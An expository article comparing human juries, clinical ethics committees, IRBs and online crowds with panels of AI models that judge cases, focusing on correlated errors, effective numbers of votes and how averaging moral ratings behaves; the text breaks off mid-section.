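# Human juries, ethics committees and crowd moral judgment as precedents for panels of AI models

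## Juries, ethics committees, crowds and model panels

A model panel is a group of AI models, or several copies of one model, that judge the same case and whose verdicts are combined into one. Developers first used these panels to grade other models' answers, and some now ask them moral questions. People have put moral questions to human groups for much longer. Trial juries decide whether a defendant is to blame. Clinical ethics committees advise on the care of patients. Institutional review boards (IRBs), called research ethics committees in Britain, decide whether a study on human subjects may start. Large crowds answer moral questions in surveys and on websites. Researchers have studied all four, and their findings are an obvious source of predictions about model panels. How good those predictions are depends on how similar model panels are to the human groups, and on why people in groups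 behave as they do.

| Body | Members | Discussion | Rule for a verdict | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial jury (US) | 6 to 12 citizens, drawn at random and then screened | Yes, in private | Unanimity to convict of a serious offence | Binding |
| Clinical ethics consultation | One consultant, a small team or a committee, mostly hospital staff | Usually | No standard rule | Advisory |
| IRB | Five or more, including a scientist, a nonscientist and an outsider | Yes, at a meeting | Majority of those present | Binding on the researcher |
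| Crowd | Anyone who answers, often thousands | Usually none | Average or count | None of its own |

### The four human bodies

Juries are deliberately made up of amateurs. American federal courts draw jurors mainly from voter lists, and the U.S. Code (2009) sets the aim of "a fair cross section of the community". U.S. Courts' *Juror Selection Process* explains that the judge and the lawyers then question the candidates, a step called voir dire. Some candidates are excused because of their answers, and the lawyers may strike a certain number more without giving a reason. A seated jury is therefore a random sample that two opposing sides have trimmed. Its members hear at most one case, according to U.S. Courts' *Types of Juries*. In a criminal trial they decide whether the government has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while in a civil trial the plaintiff needs only to show that the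 claim is more likely true than not.

The voting rule, the share of members who must agree, varies from place to place. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), as summarised by SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court held that no American state may convict anyone of a serious offence without a unanimous verdict. In England and Wales, the *Juries Act 1974* allows a verdict when ten jurors agree in a jury of eleven or twelve, or nine in a jury of ten. A jury that cannot reach the required number is called a hung jury, and the prosecutor may then try the case again before a new jury.

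Hospital ethics committees are much younger than juries. In 1983 about 1 percent of American hospitals had one, according to *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (2016). In *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) surveyed a sample of 600 general hospitals in 2017 and 2018 and estimated that 86 percent had an ethics consultation service. "Clinical ethics consultation" is a better name for the practice than "ethics committee", because a full committee handled only about 22 percent of cases, while small teams handled just over half and single consultants about a quarter.

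Four people typically worked on a case. Nearly half of the people who did this work were physicians or nurses, and most of the rest were social workers, chaplains and administrators. Only 8 percent had finished a fellowship or degree in bioethics. Most also got little practice, since the median service handled three cases a year.

Fox and colleagues found that, on average, an ethics consultation service recommended a single best course in 46 percent of cases, described a range of acceptable courses in 50 percent, and made no recommendation in 4 percent. The advice is not binding. Under *Ethics Consultations*, part of the American Medical Association's code for physicians, consultants advise and educate but do not decide, and a physician who rejects a recommendation should explain why.

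An IRB can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and if it refuses, it must give the investigator written reasons and a chance to reply. Except in expedited reviews, the board decides at a meeting, by a majority of the members present. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may take part in the review only to supply information, and outside experts may assist but not vote. Staff at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, whose boards have well over five members, point out an oddity in *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*: a meeting can legally go ahead without its chair but not without a nonscientist.

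Lay members can have a guaranteed seat on an ethics board and still have little influence. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies from around the world. Several describe scientists and physicians dominating the discussion, while lay members concentrated on the consent form and relied on the scientists for the rest. Boards also discuss less than their mandate covers. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* cites Lidz and colleagues, who observed 20 boards reviewing 104 research proposals. The boards asked for changes to the consent document in 88 percent of the reviews, but in half they never compared the study's risks with its benefits. That comparison is arguably a board's central moral task, so board decisions are weaker evidence about group moral judgment than they appear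 to be.

A crowd is the least structured of the four. Many people answer the same question separately, usually online, and a researcher averages or counts the answers. The result has no binding effect until someone decides to act on it. Some respondents are volunteers and others are paid, and in most designs they never learn what the others thought. On the Moral Machine website, for instance, visitors chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

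### Fact and blame in a jury's verdict

Much of the evidence on group verdicts comes from juries. A jury has to decide both what happened and whether the law's terms apply, and the facts alone don't settle the meaning of many of those terms. The official description includes only the first task, with the judge stating the law and the jury alone deciding the facts.

An invented case in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) shows the difference between a question of fact and a moral judgment. A woman has killed her partner with a kitchen knife during a late-night argument. She tells the court that he had been threatening her for weeks and came at her with a bottle. Whether he held a bottle is a question of fact, with a true answer even if nobody can now establish it. Jurors who agree on every detail of the evening can still disagree about whether a frightened person in her position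 acted reasonably in reaching for the knife, because that is a moral judgment.

Self-defence, duress and necessity all call for judgments of this kind, and Wu notes that jurors draw on their common sense, life experience and moral convictions to make them. Grading blame involves both facts, such as what the defendant intended, and questions that depend partly on values, such as how careless a person must be to count as reckless. Judges usually decide punishment, the most plainly moral question in a trial. The main American exception is the death penalty, where jurors usually choose between death and prison.

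A study that records only "guilty" or "not guilty" cannot separate these parts. If large juries convicted more often than small ones in an experiment, the extra members might have remembered more of the evidence or taken a sterner view of the same evidence. Only the second explanation would tell us much about moral judgment. Moral judgment is also harder to score, because an experimenter who stages a trial can know what happened and check the jury's accuracy, but has no correct answer for how much blame the defendant deserves.

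### Panels that vote and panels that talk

Model panels come in two forms. In one, each model judges the case alone, and a rule such as majority vote or score averaging combines the verdicts. In the other, the models deliberate for several rounds before a final count, with each model reading the others' verdicts and reasons and possibly revising its own. A panel that only votes is more like a crowd than a jury, because its members never discuss the case.

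Oddly, the jury label comes from a panel of that sort. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) looked for a better way to grade the output of language models. The usual method was to have one large model, most often GPT-4, act as the judge. They replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, all long since superseded. Each model scored every answer on its own. The researchers took a vote when the score was "correct" or "incorrect" and an average when it ran from 1 to 5.

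They then measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the panel's kappa was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627, and the panel cost less than a seventh as much to run. The panel also reduced single judges' known tendency to favour their own output. For example, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second in a group of models, while human voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers, had ranked it fourth.

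The panel's advantage over a single model was less clear than the headline comparison suggests. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to "overthink", its score rose to 0.725, which closed most of the gap with the panel. On another question set, Haiku alone scored slightly higher than the panel it belonged to (0.873 against 0.867).

The models were checking answers against a reference or rating their quality, not making moral judgments. Verga and colleagues compare their method to the human practice of pooling several annotators' labels. They used "juries" in the title but "panel" in the text, and later papers also use courtroom vocabulary. The juries in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accept a piece of database code only if every model on the committee agrees. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine leading models carried only about two votes' worth of independent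 information because their errors were correlated (they tended to go wrong on the same cases).

### Models that imitate jurors

A model panel gives its own verdict. Some researchers instead use models to predict what human jurors would do. The two uses are easy to confuse because both produce a set of verdicts from a set of models.

Wu's JuryBench is a predictive simulation. It consists of 500 invented American criminal cases, written by GPT-5.4 and checked by a practising lawyer, and twelve juror profiles, each with a background and a political score from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). Twenty models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played all twelve jurors in every case, with and without a statement from the defendant. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the design as described (960 for each case) would give 480,000. Each simulated juror decided without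 discussing the case with the others.

Simulated jurors with conservative profiles gave harsher verdicts than those with liberal ones, and jurors tended to be more lenient toward defendants whose background resembled their own. For 15 of the 20 models, the average verdict was more severe with the defendant's statement than without it. Wu finds similar patterns in research on human juries and counts the resemblance in the simulation's favour. The resemblance is useful to a lawyer rehearsing a trial, but leniency toward people like oneself would be a defect in a panel that had to reach a fair verdict.

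The disagreement in JuryBench also has an unusual source, the profiles in the prompt. When one model reaches different verdicts as a conservative small-business owner and as a liberal law-firm assistant, that is weak evidence about whether two models would disagree if asked for their own views. Simulated clinical ethics panels can make a model's own view even harder to identify, since a model instructed to speak as a nurse or a chaplain is partly giving its opinion and partly imitating someone in that role.

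### When a human finding is a precedent

Applying a finding about people to models requires knowing what researchers observed in people, what caused it, and whether that cause is present in models. Without knowing the cause, the resemblance between juries and model panels does not establish that panels will behave as juries do.

Jurors tire during long deliberations, and a holdout, a member who keeps to a minority verdict under pressure from the rest, may give up in the evening a point he would have defended that morning. To the extent that fatigue produces agreement among jurors, that agreement is no guide to models, because a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, are the same in the fortieth round as in the first. Something like fatigue could still appear, since the transcript grows with every round and a model may handle a very long text less well than a short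 one. The remedy would be to shorten the transcript rather than to break for the night, as a jury would.

For most models in JuryBench, 70 to 80 percent of verdicts were the same with or without the defendant's statement. Wu compares this with an old rule of thumb that about 80 percent of human jurors make up their minds after the opening remarks, and suggests that the models have a similar inertia. The figures are similar, but the proposed cause in people is that a juror builds a story early in the trial and then looks for evidence that fits it. The simulated jurors had no chance to form a story early, because each received all the materials together, with the statement in one condition and without it in the other. The comparison is therefore between two separate decisions, and perhaps the verdicts matched because the rest of the file was the same both times. A fairer test would ask the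 model for a verdict on the evidence alone, then present the statement in the same conversation and ask again.

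## How many independent opinions a panel holds

The mathematical argument for panels dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published what later writers named the jury theorem. The theorem applies when the question has a right answer, each member is more likely than not to find it, and the members vote independently, so that one member's mistake on a case doesn't make another's more likely. A majority vote then becomes more reliable as the panel grows, and in a very large panel it is almost certain to be right.

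Even a small panel can be much more accurate than its individual members. Suppose each member is independently right 70 percent of the time. In a panel of three, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right about 78 percent of the time. With nine members, the majority is right 90 percent of the time. If each member is right only 40 percent of the time, majority voting lowers accuracy to 35 percent with three members and 27 percent with nine.

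Counting a panel's errors on a moral question requires a substitute for the right answer, usually the verdict that most human annotators gave. An "error" is then any answer that differs from that substitute, so choosing a different substitute can change the panel's error count.

### How shared mistakes cancel the gain

The assumption that members form their opinions independently is the one most likely to fail. Jurors hear the same witnesses, and colleagues on a hospital ethics committee have had similar training. Several members can therefore make the same mistake because of a convincing liar or a shared professional habit, even before they influence each other in discussion.

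Suppose two-thirds of cases are easy, and each panel member gets 90 percent of those right. The other third are misleading, and each member gets only 30 percent of those right. Each member is then right 70 percent of the time overall. A majority of nine is almost always right on the easy cases but right on only 10 percent of the misleading ones, so adding eight members to the first leaves overall accuracy at 70 percent.

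Error correlation, written r, measures this overlap. It is 0 when one member's error is no guide to another's, and 1 when all members err on exactly the same cases. In the example it is 0.38. A formula from survey statistics converts r into an effective number of votes for a panel of n members:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n. If the votes have correlation r, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times larger, so the panel is only as steady as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. For nine members with r = 0.391, the multiplier is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.13, which gives 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 effective votes. As n grows, the number of effective votes approaches but never exceeds 1/r, or about 2.6 here. At that correlation, going from six members to twelve would add less than a quarter of an effective vote.

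The effective number of votes measures information. It does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. If nine members copied one shared opinion on 38 percent of cases and voted independently on the rest, r would again be 0.38, but the majority would be right about 82 percent of the time instead of 70.

### Kohli's nine models

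The value 0.391 comes from the panel that Kohli tested in May 2026. Its nine models, from seven families, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of three language datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they picked the likelier of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. The models also judged 1,000 items from RewardBench, picking the better of two chatbot answers, with the correct choice supplied by the dataset.

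| Dataset | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Predicted for independent votes | r | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 0.354 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 0.328 | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 0.440 | 1.99 |

The panel tied with its best member on MNLI and did worse than it on every other dataset. Kohli also measured how each model erred on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated nine models with the same error patterns voting independently. On the three language datasets, the real panel scored 7.6, 14 and 22 points below the simulated one.

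Beating the best member is a severe test for a panel, because nobody can identify that member without an answer key. By Kohli's error rates, the average model was right on 67.5 percent of MNLI items, so the panel's 72 percent was a gain over picking a model blindly, as one usually must for moral questions. A panel with few effective votes can still beat all its members. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 judges (models combined with different prompts) whose r was 0.36. They amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every one of them.

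Unanimity was weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If the models had been independent but had the same answering tendencies, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Every model was wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. But on 22 of those 51, fewer than half of the human annotators chose the label counted as correct, so some of these shared errors look more like minority opinions than mistakes.

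More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried one method that infers each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement and another that weights each model by its known accuracy. The best result from these two methods closed 11 percent of the gap to independent voting. Weights designed to offset the correlations closed 21 percent on RewardBench but cut accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 86.2 percent. Removing a model often worked better. For six of the nine models, removing that model alone raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI.

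Kohli also tried rewording the instructions on MNLI, reordering the answers and making the models' output more random, but r barely changed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised r to 0.456, which lowered the effective votes to 1.94, and accuracy fell to 69.2 percent. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors, which is plausible, but the experiment only shows that the two rose together.

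### The comparison with people

Kohli estimates that people would hold 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language datasets, roughly twice as many as the models. Kohli formed the human panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the hundred available, so the estimate does not come from a fixed group of ten people. Solving the formula for r gives about 0.08 to 0.16 for people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

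The scoring favours people, because the people who supplied the sampled labels also set the right answers. On a question with two options, at most half of these people can count as wrong, whereas most of the models can. For example, if three people answer yes or no and the majority answer counts as right, two of them can never be wrong together, however alike they think. With a hundred people the bias is weaker but still in their favour.

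Another drawback of drawing from a pool is that the fourth "member" is a different person on every item. The estimate therefore describes a random set of strangers, and four colleagues on a hospital ethics consultation may have much more in common.

The number of independent opinions in a panel also depends on how it is measured. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three datasets and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, so more than tripling the panel added none. They then estimated how many randomly drawn human answers the panel was worth. It was worth 2.3 to 3.8, depending on the dataset, when the aim was to reproduce the spread of human answers, and 4.2 to 6.5 when they measured how varied the models' departures from that spread were.

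People may well be more independent than models. But Kohli's factor of two is probably too high, and it comes from tasks about language, not ethics.

### Why different models err alike

The same pattern appears outside Kohli's panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, and 349 on another leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Random choice underestimates how often independent respondents would agree, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

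Shared errors weaken a panel whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent and the best single model scored 90.5 percent, even though at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions.

Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or an underlying architecture, or were similar in size. Mixing model families on a panel helps, but sometimes only a little. In Kohli's panel the correlation within families was only 0.047 higher than across them, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies. The difference was larger in *SynthAVE*, at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

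Even a clear drop in correlation may not prevent many joint mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) paired 15 open-weight models and read their verdicts on true and false claims from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation (r) from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. That share rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way.

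If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of p² + r × p(1 − p). When p is 20 percent, that rate is 4 percent if their errors are independent, 8.2 percent if the correlation is 0.26, and 9.8 percent if it is 0.36. Choosing more accurate members can therefore reduce shared errors as much as choosing more varied ones.

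More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for developer and architecture, and Hossain and colleagues found the same in newer models. On 400 RewardBench pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 percent of the time on average, but r was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. Among five small open models, r was only 0.20.

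The cause of the correlation is still unclear. Models from different companies can share training text and training methods, much as doctors share textbooks. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause by training three small models further on human preferences, and the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

A faulty answer key could also make the models' errors look correlated, and this would matter most for the best models. Suppose 4 percent of the reference answers are wrong, and each model independently misjudges 4 percent of items. Whenever the key is wrong, nearly all the models will answer correctly and be marked wrong. Their measured r would be about 0.46, even though their real mistakes were independent.

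### Error correlation on moral cases

Direct measurements on moral questions are scarce. The closest is a second test by Hossain and colleagues on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about the safety of chatbot answers. The test counted the answer the dataset marks as preferred as right. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, r was 0.60, which is equivalent to 1.37 effective votes. Their majority chose the preferred answer on 68 percent of pairs and the average member on 71 percent, so on this test voting was slightly worse than picking one of the three at random.

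A larger panel, which added three Gemini models and the five small open ones, had 3.11 effective votes and matched the preferred answer on 71.3 percent of pairs. Much of the added independence came from the small models, whose mistakes had little in common with those of the large ones. Independence isn't useful in itself, since a model that answered at random would also be uncorrelated with the others. On RewardBench, the larger panel scored 91.5 percent, compared with 93.3 percent for the original three.

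*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday ethics, found a similar correlation. The researchers gave 500 short items to human annotators and to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. In a typical item, someone offers an excuse for neglecting a duty, and the annotator decides whether the excuse is reasonable. In place of a correct answer, the researchers use the majority verdict of three people as a point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth".

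Each of the three models departed from the human majority on about 11.4 percent of items, but any two of them disagreed with each other on only 8.8 percent. Any two must therefore have departed together on about 7 percent of items, compared with 1.3 percent if their departures were independent. This gives a correlation (r) of about 0.56 between their departures, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

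Two models agreed on the verdict for 91.2 percent of items, only slightly more often than two human annotators, who agreed on 88.1 percent. The gap was much wider for reasons. When Machidon and colleagues asked which principles made an action wrong, the overlap between two models' lists averaged 0.69, compared with 0.42 for two people, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. When three models agree, their reasons may therefore amount to little more than one argument.

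When several models disagree with the human annotators in the same way on a moral case, it is also hard to tell whether the models are wrong. If three models reject an excuse that two of three annotators accepted, the models may share a blind spot or the annotators may have been too lenient, and a correlation cannot show which.

Some researchers avoid the problem by dropping the human reference. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, combined several models' ratings of 42,501 social dilemmas and scored each model against the combined rating. They say they value "coherence over correctness", but by that standard a mistake that every model made would count as a success.

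*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) measured only agreement between models and did not score their verdicts against a right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B gave yes-or-no verdicts on 100 moral scenarios. They were unanimous on 79, so in those scenarios any one of the five would have given the same verdict as the panel.

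Madur describes agreement on the other 21 as close to chance, but selecting for split votes guarantees roughly that result, because when five yes-or-no votes are split, at most six of the ten possible pairs can agree. Switching on the models' reasoning modes barely changed agreement across the whole set (0.78 before and 0.79 after, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the rise in correlation that Kohli saw with step-by-step reasoning may not extend to moral verdicts.

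A panel looks more useful when the aim is to reflect how people divide. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge each other's conduct. They measured division by the share of commenters who found the conduct acceptable. Ten models, now superseded, together judged each dilemma many times. The panel's share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the commenters' share by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for the best single models. Where commenters split almost evenly, the panel was off by about 30 points, and even the best models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

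## Averaging moral judgments without discussion

A panel can answer with a number instead of a yes or no, such as a rating of someone's blame from 0 to 6. The simplest way to combine the numbers is to average them. The classic example of how well this can work is averaging people's guesses of an ox's weight.

Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once butchered, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton analysed the 787 legible entries in *Vox Populi* (1907). Some entrants were butchers and farmers, while others probably knew little about cattle. Half of the guesses fell outside the range from 1,162 to 1,236 pounds, but the median, or middle, guess was 1,207 pounds, and Galton gave the true weight as 1,198.

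The crowd had done even better than Galton thought. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found copying errors in Galton's worksheets. The correct median was 1,208 pounds, and the mean of all the guesses was 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight.

### Scattered error and shared bias

Suppose an ox weighs 1,200 pounds and five people guess 1,100, 1,150, 1,210, 1,240 and 1,300. The guesses are off by 60 pounds on average, but their mean is 1,200 because the errors above and below the true weight cancel. Now suppose a thick coat makes the ox look 80 pounds heavier to everyone. The guesses become 1,180, 1,230, 1,290, 1,320 and 1,380, and their mean is 1,280. Averaging again removes the scattered errors but leaves the shared bias of 80 pounds.

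If n independent guesses share a bias b and otherwise scatter with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of their mean is

b² + s²/n

If s is 60 pounds, close to the spread of Galton's guesses, and b is 20 pounds, a single guess is typically off by 63 pounds, the mean of nine guesses by 28, and the mean of a hundred by 21. The typical error of the mean never falls below 20 pounds, however large the crowd. Correlated errors in a panel are shared biases that vary from case to case, so they limit the effective number of votes.

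Galton thought his crowd had done well partly because its judgments were "unbiassed by passion and uninfluenced by oratory". A panel can easily avoid the influence of oratory if its members never talk, but it is harder to keep passion from biasing their judgments on a moral question.

### What an average moral judgment measures

The ox could be weighed to check the crowd's estimate, but there is no similar way to check a rating of how much blame a person deserves. The average of a panel's moral ratings reliably estimates the average that the whole population behind the panel would give, and a larger panel estimates it more precisely. But the population's own error, b, is unknown and may be large. Free citizens in a slaveholding society might have rated slavery as barely wrong, and surveying more of them would only have made the estimate of their average rating more precise.

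Galton argued for the median because a majority would consider any other figure too high or too low. This argument does not depend on there being a true value. His biographer Karl Pearson recounts in *Statistical Investigations* that Galton rejected the mean because it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". Galton suggested that juries could set damages by a show of hands on two named sums, counting who wanted an award below the smaller sum, between the two, or above the larger. The median could then be calculated without any juror having to name a figure.

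This argument about fair decisions may suit moral questions better than one about accuracy, but it fails when opinion splits into two camps. If half a panel rates an act 0 and the other half rates it 6, the mean is 3, a rating nobody gave, and the median could be any figure from 0 to 6. An average is therefore hard to interpret without the spread of the ratings.

### Agreement on outrage, disagreement on dollars

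How much people agree in their moral judgments can depend more on the scale they answer on than on who they are. The main evidence comes from research on punitive damages, the money that a civil defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein found that people agreed closely about how outrageous a company's conduct was but disagreed widely about how much it should pay. They also wrote a less technical account of the experiment, *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997).

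In the study, 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, each read ten short cases in which a customer sued a company over an injury. There were 28 versions of the cases in all. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and another rated how severely to punish it, both from 0 to 6. A third group set an award in dollars.

The researchers simulated juries without deliberation by drawing twelve answers at random for each case and taking the median as the verdict. They repeated this to get many sets of 28 verdicts, then measured the correlation between one set and another. A correlation of 1 would mean that a second round of juries perfectly reproduced the pattern of the first.

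| Scale | Juries of 12 | Juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Award in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In the case that drew the highest punishment ratings, the median award was $2 million, but 95 percent of the simulated juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million. The amount a company had to pay for the same conduct could therefore depend heavily on which twelve people were on its jury. Using each jury's mean instead of its median made the awards even less predictable, as one would expect from Galton's remark about cranks.

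Sunstein and colleagues attribute the difference to scaling without a modulus, the psychological term for rating things without a shared reference point. A modulus for loudness might be an instruction to call a certain noise "5" and rate others against it. Without one, each person picks their own starting point. One listener may call a noise 10 and another call it 200. If the first then rates a louder noise 25, the second may well rate it 500, so they agree that it is two and a half times as loud but give very different numbers. Dollars have no upper limit, and the respondents had no reference award. The 0 to 6 scales were fixed at both ends, and Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, adds that the ends were labeled, from "completely acceptable" to "absolutely outrageous".

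A further test supports this explanation. Dollar juries' awards correlated at 0.42 with those of other dollar juries, but at 0.51 with punishment juries' ratings. The researchers also converted punishment ratings into dollars with one formula, fitted to the whole sample's answers. In 25 of the 28 cases, the converted ratings came closer to the sample's median award than the dollar juries' awards did, and in the typical case the dollar juries' error was more than twice as large. People who struggled to name a sum evidently shared a view about punishment that the dollar scale obscured.

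The close agreement on punishment comes partly from pooling. If the ratings of two single respondents have a correlation of a, the mean ratings of two juries of twelve have a correlation of 12a / (1 + 11a). Setting a to 0.4 gives 0.89, the figure in the table. The calculation is approximate because the researchers used medians, but it suggests that individuals agreed moderately and that pooling their ratings raised the correlation. The cases also ranged from nearly blameless conduct to gross negligence, which made them easy to rank. A panel given only borderline cases would probably show less agreement.

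Average punishment ratings hardly differed between social groups. The correlation between men's and women's ratings was 0.97, although women were slightly more severe, and the correlation across age and income groups was about 0.99. The researchers caution that this agreement may not hold for subjects such as race discrimination. Their respondents read brief summaries, whereas real jurors hear lawyers on both sides and discuss the award. Exxon paid for the study, and large companies have an interest in evidence that punitive awards are erratic.

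It is better to ask a model panel for ratings on a bounded scale with labelled points, then convert them into fines or prison terms with one formula. Asking each model for a sum of money risks the same problems. It is an open question whether the models' figures would vary as widely as the Texans' did, since models trained on similar text may have learned similar ideas of a normal award. Even if their figures agreed for that reason, the shared starting point could still be arbitrary.

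The scale can also change which considerations affect the result. Respondents gave large and medium-sized companies similar outrage and punishment ratings, but awarded an average of about $1 million against large companies and $526,000 against medium-sized ones. They apparently thought a rich company must pay more to be punished equally, a judgment that outrage ratings alone would not capture.

### Who answers

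The Moral Machine, a website of dilemmas about driverless cars, has the largest collection of moral verdicts. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* (Behavioral Scientist), the site's creators count forty million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine features, including the number of people at risk, their age and whether they were crossing legally. Visitors mostly spared people over animals and the young over the old.

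With forty million decisions, the s²/n term in the formula is nearly zero, but b is unchanged. The visitors chose to come, and the creators describe them as internet-connected, tech-savvy people curious about driverless cars. They were also unevenly spread across countries. MIT News reports that 130 countries supplied at least 100 responses each, so about 100 others supplied fewer.

The pooled result depends on how countries are weighted, because their visitors answered differently. Where the rule of law is strong, visitors were more willing to spare people crossing legally at the expense of jaywalkers, while elsewhere the legality of the crossing made little difference. Suppose 80 percent of people in one country and 50 percent in another would spare the law-abiding pedestrian. If nine in ten visitors come from the first country, the pooled figure is 77 percent, but if the two countries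 count equally, it is 65 percent. Choosing between those figures requires a moral judgment about whose opinion should count.

The Moral Machine's creators don't want anyone to program cars with its results. They see the results as information for policymakers, who may have reasons to overrule the crowd. A German expert commission, for example, rejected any discrimination by age, although the public largely approved of sparing children rather than the elderly.

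The Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole (AITA) has richer cases, since its users describe conflicts from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) lists the four possible verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other side is, everyone is, or nobody is. Each verdict therefore says whether the poster was at fault and whether the other side was. The researchers merge the four into two categories that record only whether the poster was at fault. This makes the verdicts easier to count, but it puts quarrels in which both sides behaved badly in the same category as those in which only the poster did.

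*Scruples* (2020), a dataset built from the forum, contains 32,766 stories and 626,714 judgments. It includes the tally for each verdict instead of only the winner, so researchers can see how divided the community was. Stories have an average of 19 judgments but a median of eight, because a few popular stories attract far more than the rest.

Eight judgments are too few to measure accurately how a community divides. If 70 percent of the community would excuse the poster, eight random members would split evenly 14 percent of the time, and a majority of them would condemn the poster 6 percent of the time. With a hundred members, the observed share would usually be within 5 points of the true 70 percent. Some of the disagreement between a model and a "human verdict" on such stories may therefore be sampling noise.

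Even a long thread isn't a random sample of opinion, because readers choose which stories to answer. They also hear only the poster's side and can often see earlier verdicts before giving their own. A model that matches AITA verdicts therefore matches the judgments of Reddit users who choose to comment, and their standards may differ from other people's.

### When agreement is evidence of competence

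Nobody can check a moral panel's judgments against an answer key, so people may be tempted to treat agreement as a sign of quality. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier work out when that is reasonable. Condorcet's theorem assumes competent voters and concludes that their majority is probably right. They reverse the inference and ask what an observer can learn from agreement without knowing the right answer or how competent anyone is.

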